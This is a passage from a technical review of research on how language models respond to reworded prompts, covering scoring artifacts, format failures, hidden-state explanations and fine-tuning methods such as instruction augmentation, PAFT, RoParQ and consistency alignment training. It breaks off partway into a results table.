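Some wordings push a model toward a particular answer. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) changed yes-or-no questions by substituting synonyms, substituting antonyms, adding an expression that seeks agreement, or adding a stronger one. Many of the open and commercial models they tested answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms, which reverse the correct answer, as when "Is the shop open?"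 becomes "Is the shop closed?"

Antonym tests can show that a model contradicts itself, but not why. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that when a question changes from "do you approve?" to "do you oppose?", the verdict, the answer word and its printed position are tied together. A model that fails may lean toward approving, toward the word "yes", or toward whichever option comes first, and a single flipped question cannot distinguish these tendencies.

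The newest commercial models react strongly to how sure the user sounds. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared questions ending in "right?" with questions ending in "maybe?" across 106 models. Of these, 103 models, both old and new, agreed more often when the question ended in "maybe?". The average difference across all 106 was 27.3 points. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?".

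However, not all of the 46-point gap is inconsistency. The paper attributes part of it to the fact that "I should go with Luna, maybe?" makes a weaker claim than "I should go with Luna, right?" and is therefore easier to agree with. The gap is also the opposite of what simple flattery would produce, which is more agreement with the confident user. Some models may have learned to push back when a user presses for a yes. That could be useful, although the user's confidence doesn't affect which option is better.

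### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can give the same answer under two phrasings and still get two different scores. Benchmarks often use one of two automatic scoring methods that make this likely. In answer extraction, a program looks for the answer in an expected place or form. In likelihood scoring, which Hejabi and colleagues use for labels, the model writes nothing, and the option to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

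Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these methods create much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the instruction, the request for an answer and the option labels. Hua and colleagues scored the results both automatically and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

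On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but 12 values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the correct figure is probably 0.017.) The judge also made the rankings of the models more stable. The table below gives the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

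| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The results on MATH suggest that the instability comes from crude scoring, not from automatic scoring in general. The program used on MATH simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. On the three multiple-choice sets, the comparison covers only the four open models, so the correlation changes a lot if just two models trade places. Even so, a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, means the rankings changed considerably.

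The last column shows considerable variation on individual questions, although Hua and colleagues read it as proof that templates barely matter. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge was almost constant across templates even though 14% of its answers in the human check changed between right and wrong. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models always took the most probable token. The judge therefore removed most of the variation in total scores but left a good deal on individual questions.

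People marked the same answers as the judge and mostly agreed with it, so the choice of judge is less of a concern than it may seem. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also changed the results little on ARC-Challenge. However, both judges were given the same instructions, and Subasic and colleagues found that rewording such instructions can change the verdicts.

Sadrieh makes almost the opposite complaint about likelihood scoring, which the thesis calls rank classification. The correct option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, while the model's actual reply may change completely, including its first token, its form and whether it follows the instruction. A deployed model has no list of options to rank, so stability on this test does not guarantee stability in use. Capable models also score close to the maximum, so differences between training methods are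 hard to see. Sadrieh therefore has the models generate their answers and scores them with ROUGE-L.

Likelihood scoring can underestimate or overestimate a model's accuracy, depending on the text it scores. Gemma-2-9B's lowest accuracy, 0.25, is the same as guessing among four options. Under that template, the program was probably comparing labels or texts that the model would never have used to begin its reply, so the measured accuracy fell even though the model could answer the questions correctly. Likelihood scoring overestimates accuracy when the scored text suits the model and the correct option still scores highest, but the model's generated reply is wrong. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows how much an option's wording affects its score. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase raised the log-likelihoods of right and wrong options by similar amounts.

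ROUGE-L also depends on format, because it penalizes a correct reply for being longer than the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "yes" and the model replies "Yes, the premise implies the hypothesis." One of the six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the F1 score is 0.29. The reply "yes" would score 1. If half the templates elicit the short reply and half the long one, the variance on that instance is 0.13, about half the maximum possible, although the answer never changed. Sadrieh's models were trained on brief reference answers, which should make long replies less common, but the thesis's local variance figures still don't separate changes in the answer from changes in its form.

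The human check by Hua and colleagues avoids both problems because people judged the content of generated answers one question at a time. But it covered only 50 questions per benchmark, with one model on each. They also counted a question as unstable if even one of 12 templates changed the result, so the chance that any two templates disagree on a question is lower than the reported 27%.

### Right label, broken output

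When another program has to read the reply, a correct answer in the wrong format is a real failure, not an artifact of scoring. In the 2026 workshop paper *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured both correctness and format. Eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that software can parse, with the category, a short supporting quotation and three trigger terms copied from the text. Each model got a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, each three times.

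Most models kept choosing the same category, but some stopped producing usable JSON. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the sharpest contrast:

| Prompt | Asks for a "list" of trigger terms | Replies with readable JSON | Replies that meet every requirement | Same category as with the base prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Yes | 98.6% | 50.3% | – |
| Paraphrase 1 | No | 31.2% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
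| Paraphrase 2 | Yes | 97.9% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| Paraphrase 3 | No | 30.9% | 8.1% | 95.3% |

When the model received the base prompt three times, it gave the same category in all three runs for 97.7% of the items and produced readable JSON in all three for 98.4%. Rewording therefore had a small effect on the category and a very large effect on the format, far beyond the chance variation between runs.

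The second column suggests that the four prompts differ in their requirements, although Maiti and Chowdhury describe them as identical. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 specify that the trigger terms must be a list, while paraphrases 1 and 3 require only that the field contain three distinct substrings. In the paper's example of a failure under paraphrase 1, which omits the list requirement, Qwen wrote the three terms one after another without the brackets that make a list in JSON. This is still a weakness, because a careful programmer would have inferred the list, but it is different from giving two answers to the same instruction.

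The missing word doesn't explain every failure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced readable JSON in 94.7% of cases with the base prompt and 96.0% with paraphrase 3, but only 14.8% with paraphrase 1 and 27.8% with paraphrase 2, even though paraphrase 2 asks for a list. Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed between 96% and 98% with every prompt. The wording that causes failures therefore differs between models, as does the wording that works best.

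### From a changed prompt to a changed output

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. A language model turns a prompt into a hidden state, transforms it layer by layer, and computes the probability of each possible next token from the result. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability of the token y given the state h. To a first approximation,

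$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient ∇ₕ log π describes how strongly the log-probability of y reacts to a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state. Multiplying it by the displacement h₁ − h₀ gives the estimated change in log-probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that estimate can't be larger than the product of the two lengths:

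$$\left| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0) \right| \le \left\| \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \right\| \cdot \left\| h_1 - h_0 \right\|$$

Rewording a prompt would have little effect on a model's response if either factor, the gradient or the distance between equivalent prompts, were close to zero. Liu and Chu measured both with 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the product of the two also grew. Liu and Chu argue that a language model must learn the right response to each equivalent prompt separately because it spreads them apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same class together over most of its layers.

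The bound allows for large changes but doesn't show that they happen. For example, with a gradient of length 0.1 and a displacement of length 70, the bound is 7. A change that large would multiply or divide the token's probability by about 1,100, but the estimated change is zero if the displacement is at right angles to the gradient. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small displacements, and 70 doesn't seem small. Still, Liu and Chu report that the bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it seems to carry some information about how sensitive models actually are.

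The comparison with the image classifier is less reliable. For the classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled vectors. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between two of them grows even when their directions stay the same.

Liu and Chu also forced the displacement to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports the claim that differences between hidden states cause differences in output, but some reduction was to be expected because the later layers then start from more similar input. The experiment does not explain why the states differ.

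Models may respond inconsistently partly because their hidden states reflect wording more than meaning. According to Sadrieh, Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that models' hidden states group prompts by shared words rather than by the task requested. Two prompts with similar words but different meanings can therefore be closer together than two paraphrases. In tests by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms had a larger effect than word order, which fits this account, although damaged technical terms contributed to the difference. Liu and Chu add that the template usually influences the model's raw token scores more than the question does.

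### What pretraining leaves behind

Pretraining partly explains why a model leans toward one answer in particular, which hidden states that follow wording don't explain. Takayama and colleagues found that some of the tendencies in their yes-or-no tests are already present in pretrained models, before developers teach them to follow instructions, and that later training does not fully remove them. People who write "right?" usually expect a yes and often get one, so a model that learns to continue human text could easily pick up the same pattern. An earlier conference abstract by the same group, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), reports that examples in the prompt reduce the problem.

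Later training can worsen or reduce the problem. Fine-tuning on a single template does little to teach a model to treat other phrasings the same way, and when training mixes phrasings, different phrasings can push the same weights in opposite directions. The 106-model comparison in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* also suggests that developers can change these habits considerably. In 35 models, "right?" lowered agreement significantly below the level for a neutral question, the opposite of what a simple habit of agreeing would produce.

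### Which prompts give stable results

Some prompts survive rewording better than others. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and calculation and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, which makes 132,000 prompts with the originals. Qwen-plus responded to all of them, and Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues then compared the mean score of its 11 versions with their standard deviation:

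$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

Instructions with higher average scores had more stable scores, and a straight line relating the mean to the standard deviation accounts for 70% of the differences in the mean. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it could be arithmetic. Scores cannot exceed 100, so when an instruction's average is near 100, its scores have little room to vary. A few bad responses also lower the mean and raise the standard deviation at the same time.

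The choice of variants makes this more likely. Only one of the five rewriting strategies was plain paraphrasing. Another changed the style, and the other three added irrelevant background, vague qualifications or typing errors. If each strategy supplied two variants, six of the 11 versions were harder to understand than the original. If those six all lost the same number of points and the other five lost none, the mean would fall by about 1.1 points for each point of standard deviation, which is very near the fitted slope. The study is better evidence of how models cope with messy prompts than of whether they treat equivalent prompts alike.

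Xie and colleagues next looked for words and phrases that were unusually common in instructions with high and stable scores. The two kinds that stood out were technical vocabulary, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation". Xie and colleagues suggest that such phrases leave less room for interpretation. For example, "Check the inputs" could refer to data types or to logic, while "Validate function parameters" refers to a standard programming task. But "algorithm" also marks an instruction as a coding task, and coding tasks may have more stable scores for other reasons.

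To test whether the phrases themselves help, Xie and colleagues built a program that rewrites prompts to include them, and tried it on 2,000 samples per task. In code generation, the rewriting reduced the variation in scores by 40.7% without lowering the average. This is better evidence than the word counts because it compares versions of the same task. But the rewritten prompts also add requirements, such as a particular format or a derivation in steps. They work at least partly by specifying what the user had left open, much like the sentence about dates that Errica and colleagues added to their classifier's instruction.

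Rewording can also raise scores on average. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports average gains of 6.4% in title generation, 6.3% in summarization and 6.0% in text completion when models trained on specific types of paraphrase rewrote the instructions. As with the program by Xie and colleagues, the model that carries out the task is unchanged, so a user who types the original wording gets no benefit.

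## Fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions

Developers can make the model itself less sensitive to wording by fine-tuning it on several phrasings of each instruction, all paired with the same output. Researchers call this *instruction augmentation*. According to Sadrieh, the earliest studies used handwritten templates, and later ones had language models write the phrasings because writing them by hand does not scale. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that diverse training instructions also made a text-embedding model more robust to paraphrased instructions.

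### Ten phrasings and ten instances

Zhao and colleagues train a model in two stages, and instruction augmentation is the first. (The second teaches the model to prefer its better responses over its worse ones.) For each training task, the first stage works as follows:

1. A language model (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B or ChatGPT) rewrites the task's instruction in up to 30 ways. Its prompt tells it to keep the meaning and not to carry out the instruction.
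2. The researchers draw ten phrasings and ten instances at random.
3. They combine every phrasing with every instance and leave the inputs and expected outputs unchanged. This gives 100 training examples.
4. They fine-tune the model on the examples from all tasks for three epochs, or passes through the data.

The loss is the ordinary one for SFT. For a phrasing a, an input x and an expected output y, it is

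$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid a, x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the t-th token of the expected output and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. The loss has no term that compares the responses to two phrasings. The model becomes more consistent only because it learns to produce the same expected output after each of them.

Zhao and colleagues gave both models the same number of training examples, so that extra data could not explain any improvement. The baseline is plain SFT on 100 instances per task with the original instruction. The augmented set pairs each of ten instances per task with ten phrasings of the instruction, which also makes 100 examples. With 700 training tasks, both models train on 70,000 examples. The augmented set has fewer different inputs, only ten per task compared with the baseline's 100.

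### Results on held-out tasks

The main test uses ten instances from each of 56 tasks that were not in the training data. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each task's instruction, and Zhao and colleagues paired every instance with all ten, which makes 560 questions in ten phrasings each. GPT-4 then judged which responses agreed.

| Model | CR, untuned | CR, plain SFT | CR, augmented SFT | ROUGE-L, plain SFT | ROUGE-L, augmented SFT |
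| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.775 | 0.367 | 0.376 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.390 | 0.401 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.574 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Augmentation improved both measures for all four models, but by very different amounts. Vicuna-7B gained 0.066 in CR over plain SFT, while Llama2-13B gained only 0.008. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the CR of individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.25, an average over 560 questions has a standard error of about 0.01, so the gain for Llama2-13B could easily be chance. The overall effect is more credible because all four models improved. However, most of Llama2-7B's gain in CR came from plain SFT, which raised it by almost 0.2 without any paraphrases.

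A second test set uses the original instructions of the same 56 tasks, with 100 instances each. Augmentation also raised ROUGE-L on this set, by 0.006 for Vicuna-7B and by 0.028 to 0.037 for the other three models. For those three, the gain was larger than on the paraphrases. Augmentation therefore seems to make models better at following unfamiliar instructions in general. Some of the improvement in consistency probably follows from that, because a model that understands the task more often will give the right answer more often under every phrasing.

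### When the paraphrase changes the task

Augmentation pairs every paraphrase with the original output, even if the paraphrase changes the task. Zhao and colleagues report a paraphrase precision of 93% for Vicuna-7B and 95% for ChatGPT and GPT-4, in a footnote that does not explain how they checked. If the other 5 to 7% change the task, roughly 3,500 to 4,900 of the 70,000 training examples could pair an instruction with the wrong output. For example, a paraphrase might omit the requirement to answer "True" or "False", and the model would then learn to use a format that the instruction never mentions.

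The same errors also lower test scores. At 95% precision, about 28 of the 560 test phrasings ask for something different, and a model that follows them faithfully will give responses that disagree with its others. Two randomly chosen phrasings are both correct in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95), so a model that carried out every instruction exactly as written could have a CR as low as 0.90. Augmented Vicuna-13B's 0.827 is thus closer to the best possible result than a comparison with 1.0 suggests.

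Paraphrases that keep the meaning can still be too similar to one another. Language models wrote both the training and test phrasings here, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned to handle how chatbots paraphrase. Real users leave things out, write fragments and mix the request with the material it applies to. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their phrasings may be less diverse than those of real users, and plan to collect instructions from a wide range of people.

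### How many phrasings to use

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-13B with 1, 10, 20 and 30 phrasings per task. Consistency and ROUGE scores rose up to ten phrasings and then fell. But each task always had 100 examples, so more phrasings meant fewer different inputs: 100 with one phrasing, ten with ten, five with 20 and about three with 30. The decline after ten may come entirely from this shortage of inputs, which is also Zhao and colleagues' explanation. The rise from one to ten is better evidence of the effect of adding phrasings, since it happened even though the number of different inputs fell by 90%.

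Sadrieh later varied the number of templates while keeping all the inputs, fine-tuning two small models on 48 datasets with one, two or three human-written templates per dataset, then with an average of 5.3 and 6.3. Using only templates that share the same expected answers gives the average of 5.3, and using all available templates gives 6.3. The table shows the conditional local variance, Sadrieh's main measure of how much scores on single instances vary, where lower is better.

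| Templates per dataset | Llama3.2-1B, known tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, known tasks | Llama3.2-1B, unseen tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.127 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| 6.3 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.114 | 0.119 |

On known tasks, the variance fell by more than half and then levelled off. On unseen tasks, it fell by only 23% for Llama3.2-1B and 11% for Qwen3-0.6B. The drop was larger on known tasks partly because the test for those tasks uses new instances but the same set of templates. A model trained on all the templates has therefore seen every template in the test, whereas several are new to a model trained on only one.

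Average scores also improved with more templates, though less smoothly. On unseen tasks, Llama3.2-1B's ROUGE-L rose from 0.481 with one template to 0.527 with two, fell to 0.491 with three, and rose to 0.541 with all of them. Sadrieh suspects the third template caused the drop, because training on that template alone also gave a poor score.

Adding templates in this experiment also means more training. Each model goes through its data once, so a model with six templates per dataset takes about six times as many steps as a model with one and sees every input six times. The earlier experiment had the opposite problem, because more phrasings meant fewer inputs. Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no improvement in preliminary tests, so the extra steps are a less likely explanation for any gains.

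In Sadrieh's experiments, no model fine-tuned on a single template per dataset matched the average score of the models trained on the full set. Sadrieh picked the best and worst template of each dataset by how a model trained on several templates had scored with them, then fine-tuned new models on only the best or only the worst. For Qwen3-0.6B, the worst templates gave better results on unseen tasks than the best ones (0.541 against 0.532). The best template was the same for both models in only about 30% of the datasets. Training Llama3.2-1B on only the third template of each dataset gave a lower variance (0.103) than training on all of them, but also a much lower average score (0.472).

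### A new prompt every few steps

Companies often fine-tune a model for one task using a single fixed prompt. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) show in *PAFT* that the resulting model's accuracy can depend heavily on small changes to the prompt. In their opening example, adding the word "Question" raises accuracy from 66.9% to 86.3%. Their method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), instead switches among a large pool of prompts during training.

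Ten language models write the pool of prompts for each task. They write some prompts by imitating human-written examples and others without any examples. Those written without examples are more varied but less reliable. Wei and colleagues set aside 50 prompts for testing and train on the other 400. The training program draws a prompt at random, uses it for K consecutive steps, then draws another. In the algorithm as printed, each step processes one example, so with 20,000 training examples and the default K of 4, the prompt would change 5,000 times per epoch.

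PAFT uses the same inputs and number of steps as ordinary fine-tuning, because each example appears once per epoch with whichever prompt is in use, instead of once with every phrasing. On one graphics card, training with PAFT took an average of 3.12 hours, compared with 3.02 to 3.15 hours with a fixed prompt.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on sets of multiple-choice questions and tested each version with the 50 reserved prompts. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and RACE tests reading comprehension with questions from middle and high school exams. The fixed-prompt baselines use a prompt written by people, the most accurate of the training prompts, or a prompt found by one of two search methods, BATprompt and ZOPO. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation across the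 test prompts.

| Fine-tuning prompt | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande | RACE, middle | RACE, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no fine-tuning) | 47.4 ± 9.8 | 74.7 ± 6.2 | 45.2 ± 11.8 | 71.4 ± 7.3 | 67.6 ± 6.8 |
| Written by people | 92.4 ± 2.8 | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 78.2 ± 8.0 | 79.9 ± 6.3 | 81.1 ± 4.5 |
| Most accurate | 91.3 ± 2.8 | 76.0 ± 3.9 | 66.8 ± 3.9 | 84.8 ± 4.1 | 82.5 ± 3.3 |
| BATprompt | 90.3 ± 1.8 | 83.4 ± 1.7 | 69.0 ± 4.5 | 83.9 ± 5.4 | 81.3 ± 4.2 |
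| ZOPO | 92.5 ± 2.4 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 74.8 ± 3.8 | 83.5 ± 5.1 | 82.4 ± 4.5 |
| PAFT | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 89.3 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 87.3 ± 2.2 | 85.2 ± 1.7 |

PAFT has the highest average and the smallest deviation on every dataset. On Winogrande, accuracy rose from 78.2% with the human-written prompt to 82.1% with PAFT, and the deviation fell from 8.0 points to 0.8. The PAFT row combines results from different values of K, but this makes little difference, since fixing K at 4 still gives 82.0% on Winogrande with a deviation of 1.2 points. Longer training can undo some of the benefit. With K at 1, going from three epochs to six raised the deviation on Winogrande from 1.1 points to 3.4.

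In most cases, adding prompts beyond about ten helped little. Because PAFT keeps both the inputs and the number of steps constant, it isolates the effect of the number of prompts better than the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Sadrieh, at least for tasks that the model trains on. Wei and colleagues did not compare using each prompt for K consecutive steps with fully shuffling the prompts.

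### What PAFT's models have learned

Part of the improvement probably comes from the format of the replies. The untuned model averaged 45.2% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, so some of its replies must have contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Running the tests took an average of 1.0 hour with PAFT and 4.3 to 4.8 hours with the fixed prompts, a difference that Wei and colleagues attribute to PAFT's shorter replies. A model trained on only one prompt apparently often writes long replies when given a different one. PAFT trains the model to reply briefly whatever the prompt, which is useful in practice but a smaller achievement than improving its understanding of the task.

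The paper also reports no measure of agreement between prompts on individual questions. Two prompts that each give 82% accuracy on Winogrande could still lead to different answers on up to 36% of the questions.

Most importantly, the model was trained on every task in the table. PAFT shows that a model can handle new phrasings of a task it already knows, which is much easier than handling new phrasings of a new task. After thousands of Winogrande examples, a model can identify the task from the sentence with a gap and the two options. It may learn to ignore the instruction altogether, and would then appear perfectly robust but miss a real change, such as a request for the word that does *not* fit. The held-out tasks of Zhao and colleagues prevent this shortcut, because the model has to read the instruction to find out what the task is.

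One of the printed test prompts for RACE suggests this. It reads only "Describe the setting of the article", with no place for the question or the options. With 50 test prompts and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, no prompt can have scored more than about 16 points below the average. If the test included this prompt, the model must therefore have answered the multiple-choice questions almost as well as usual under it. Presumably the model received the question and options anyway and ignored the instruction.

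Some test prompts also appear among the training prompts, although Wei and colleagues state that the two sets are entirely distinct. They print ten prompts from each set per dataset, and for HellaSwag, PIQA and RACE, one of the ten test prompts is identical to a printed training prompt. The printed Winogrande prompts don't overlap. A few repeated prompts can't explain the results, because a deviation below one point requires nearly all 50 prompts to score about the same.

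### Teaching a model to paraphrase before it answers

The methods so far present the model with one phrasing at a time. *RoParQ* instead trains it to paraphrase the question as part of its answer. Each training example contains the original question and a paraphrase of it. The fine-tuned model must restate the question in its own words and write a paraphrase, and it is supposed to check that the same option is still correct before choosing it. The paper calls this reasoning-based, paraphrase-aware SFT and uses LoRA for the training.

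*RoParQ* takes multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets, three on general knowledge and one on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, giving three wordings including the original. To find questions that a model answers reliably in some wordings but not others, *RoParQ* had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each wording with the options in eight different orders. The benchmark keeps only questions for which the model answered one or two of the three wordings correctly in all eight orders. Of the 10,274 remaining questions, 70% are for training and 15% for testing.

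To score the models, the paper introduces XParaCon, short for cross-paraphrase consistency:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\right)$$

Here n is the number of questions and σ_i is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy on question i across its three wordings. If a model answers a question correctly under all eight option orders for two wordings and under four of the eight for the third, σ_i is about 0.24. The minus sign makes higher scores better, and the logarithm means each additional point corresponds to half the average deviation. A perfectly consistent model would have an infinite score. As with local variance, a model can score well on XParaCon by being consistently wrong, so the score means little without the accuracy.

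| Model | Questions | Accuracy, before and after | XParaCon, before and after | Average deviation, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.220 → 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.158 → 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.139 → 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 | 0.264 → 0.201 |
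| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 | 0.151 → 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 | 0.045 → 0.035 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. Accuracy on general knowledge also rose. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent but lost over five points of accuracy, while Mistral-7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Mistral-7B's accuracy before fine-tuning was only 34%, which probably made it look more consistent than it was.

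*RoParQ* concludes that fine-tuning lets small models reach the consistency of much larger ones, but its figures give limited support for this. On general knowledge, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.629 (an average deviation of 0.162), while the untuned 70B version scored 3.219 (0.107). Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B also stayed below the larger models in their families. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the 30B model in its family, which scored 4.034, but it had already done so before fine-tuning.

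It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from training. *RoParQ* tested the fine-tuned models with a prompt that asks for a paraphrase first, and the untuned models with a plain prompt. Writing a paraphrase before answering might also help an untuned model, but the paper does not test this. The required format also limits the promised check. On general-knowledge questions, the model writes a paraphrase, then the answer, then its reasoning, so the reasoning cannot affect the answer. The reasoning comes before the answer only on mathematics questions.

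The benchmark favors Llama-3.1-8B because it contains only questions on which that model was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model, even a harmful one, would probably make it look more stable on those questions, and it did show the largest gain on both sets of questions. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B were not used to select the questions, so their smaller gains on general knowledge are probably a better guide to what the method can do. Even for these two models, training on this kind of question could account for some of the improvement, because the study did not test versions fine-tuned on the same questions without paraphrases.

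## Preference training on the model's own responses

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on correct outputs, so the model learns nothing about its own mistakes. Preference training uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. People usually supply the preferences, but in *consistency alignment training* (CAT), the second stage of the method by Zhao and colleagues, the model both writes and grades the responses.

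### How CAT builds its pairs

CAT starts with the model from the first stage, which has trained on ten phrasings of each instruction, and reuses the same data. For each input:

1. The model responds once under each of the ten phrasings.
2. The same model checks whether each response is the expected type of answer, such as one of the allowed labels or a title.
3. It also checks whether the response is correct.
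4. A response of the wrong type gets a reward of 0, a response of the right type that is incorrect gets 1, and a correct response gets 2.
5. A program pairs every response that has a reward of 2 with every response that has less.

Suppose the responses to four phrasings of an instruction receive rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 2. The first and fourth responses each form one pair with the second and another with the third, which makes four pairs. The responses with rewards of 1 and 0 don't form a pair because neither is correct.

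An input with k correct responses out of ten gives k(10 − k) pairs, which is 25 when five are correct and nine when only one is. It gives none when all ten are correct or all ten are wrong, so the pairs come only from inputs where the model succeeded under some phrasings and failed under others. The first stage had already trained the model on the correct outputs, so the model may have answered many inputs correctly every time. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were left.

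### The ranking loss and the added SFT term

CAT trains on the pairs with a ranking loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

Here r_i and r_j are the rewards of the worse and the better response, and p_i and p_j are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the better response has a log-probability of −12 and the worse one −10, the worse one is about 7.4 times as probable and the loss is −10 − (−12) = 2. Training then raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. Once the better response is at least as probable as the worse one, the loss is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

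As printed, the formula doesn't adjust for length, and each additional token lowers a response's probability by multiplying it by a number below 1. If the good response above has 12 tokens and the bad one has five, the good one already has the higher average log-probability per token (−1 against −2), but the loss is still 2. The paper also doesn't specify which phrasing is used to compute the two probabilities. This matters because using the phrasing that produced the bad response would directly teach the model to replace its mistake with an answer it gave under another phrasing.

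A model can also satisfy the ranking loss by making the bad response less probable without making the good one any more probable. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the ordinary SFT loss with a weight λ:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{rank}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

This term trains the model on its own highest-graded response instead of the reference output. For Vicuna-13B, ROUGE scores were higher with the term's weight, λ, at 0.5 or 1 than at 0, but they fell at 10, where the model mostly imitates its best responses and learns little from the bad ones. CAT adds three epochs of training, and the paper doesn't compare it with three more epochs of the first stage. The run with λ at 10 is the paper's closest substitute for that control, and its lower scores suggest that the comparison between good and bad responses does contribute something.

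### What CAT adds to the first stage

Zhao and colleagues tested CAT on the same 56 held-out tasks as the first stage, with λ at 1:

| Model | CR, first stage | CR, after CAT | ROUGE-L, first stage | ROUGE-L, after CAT |
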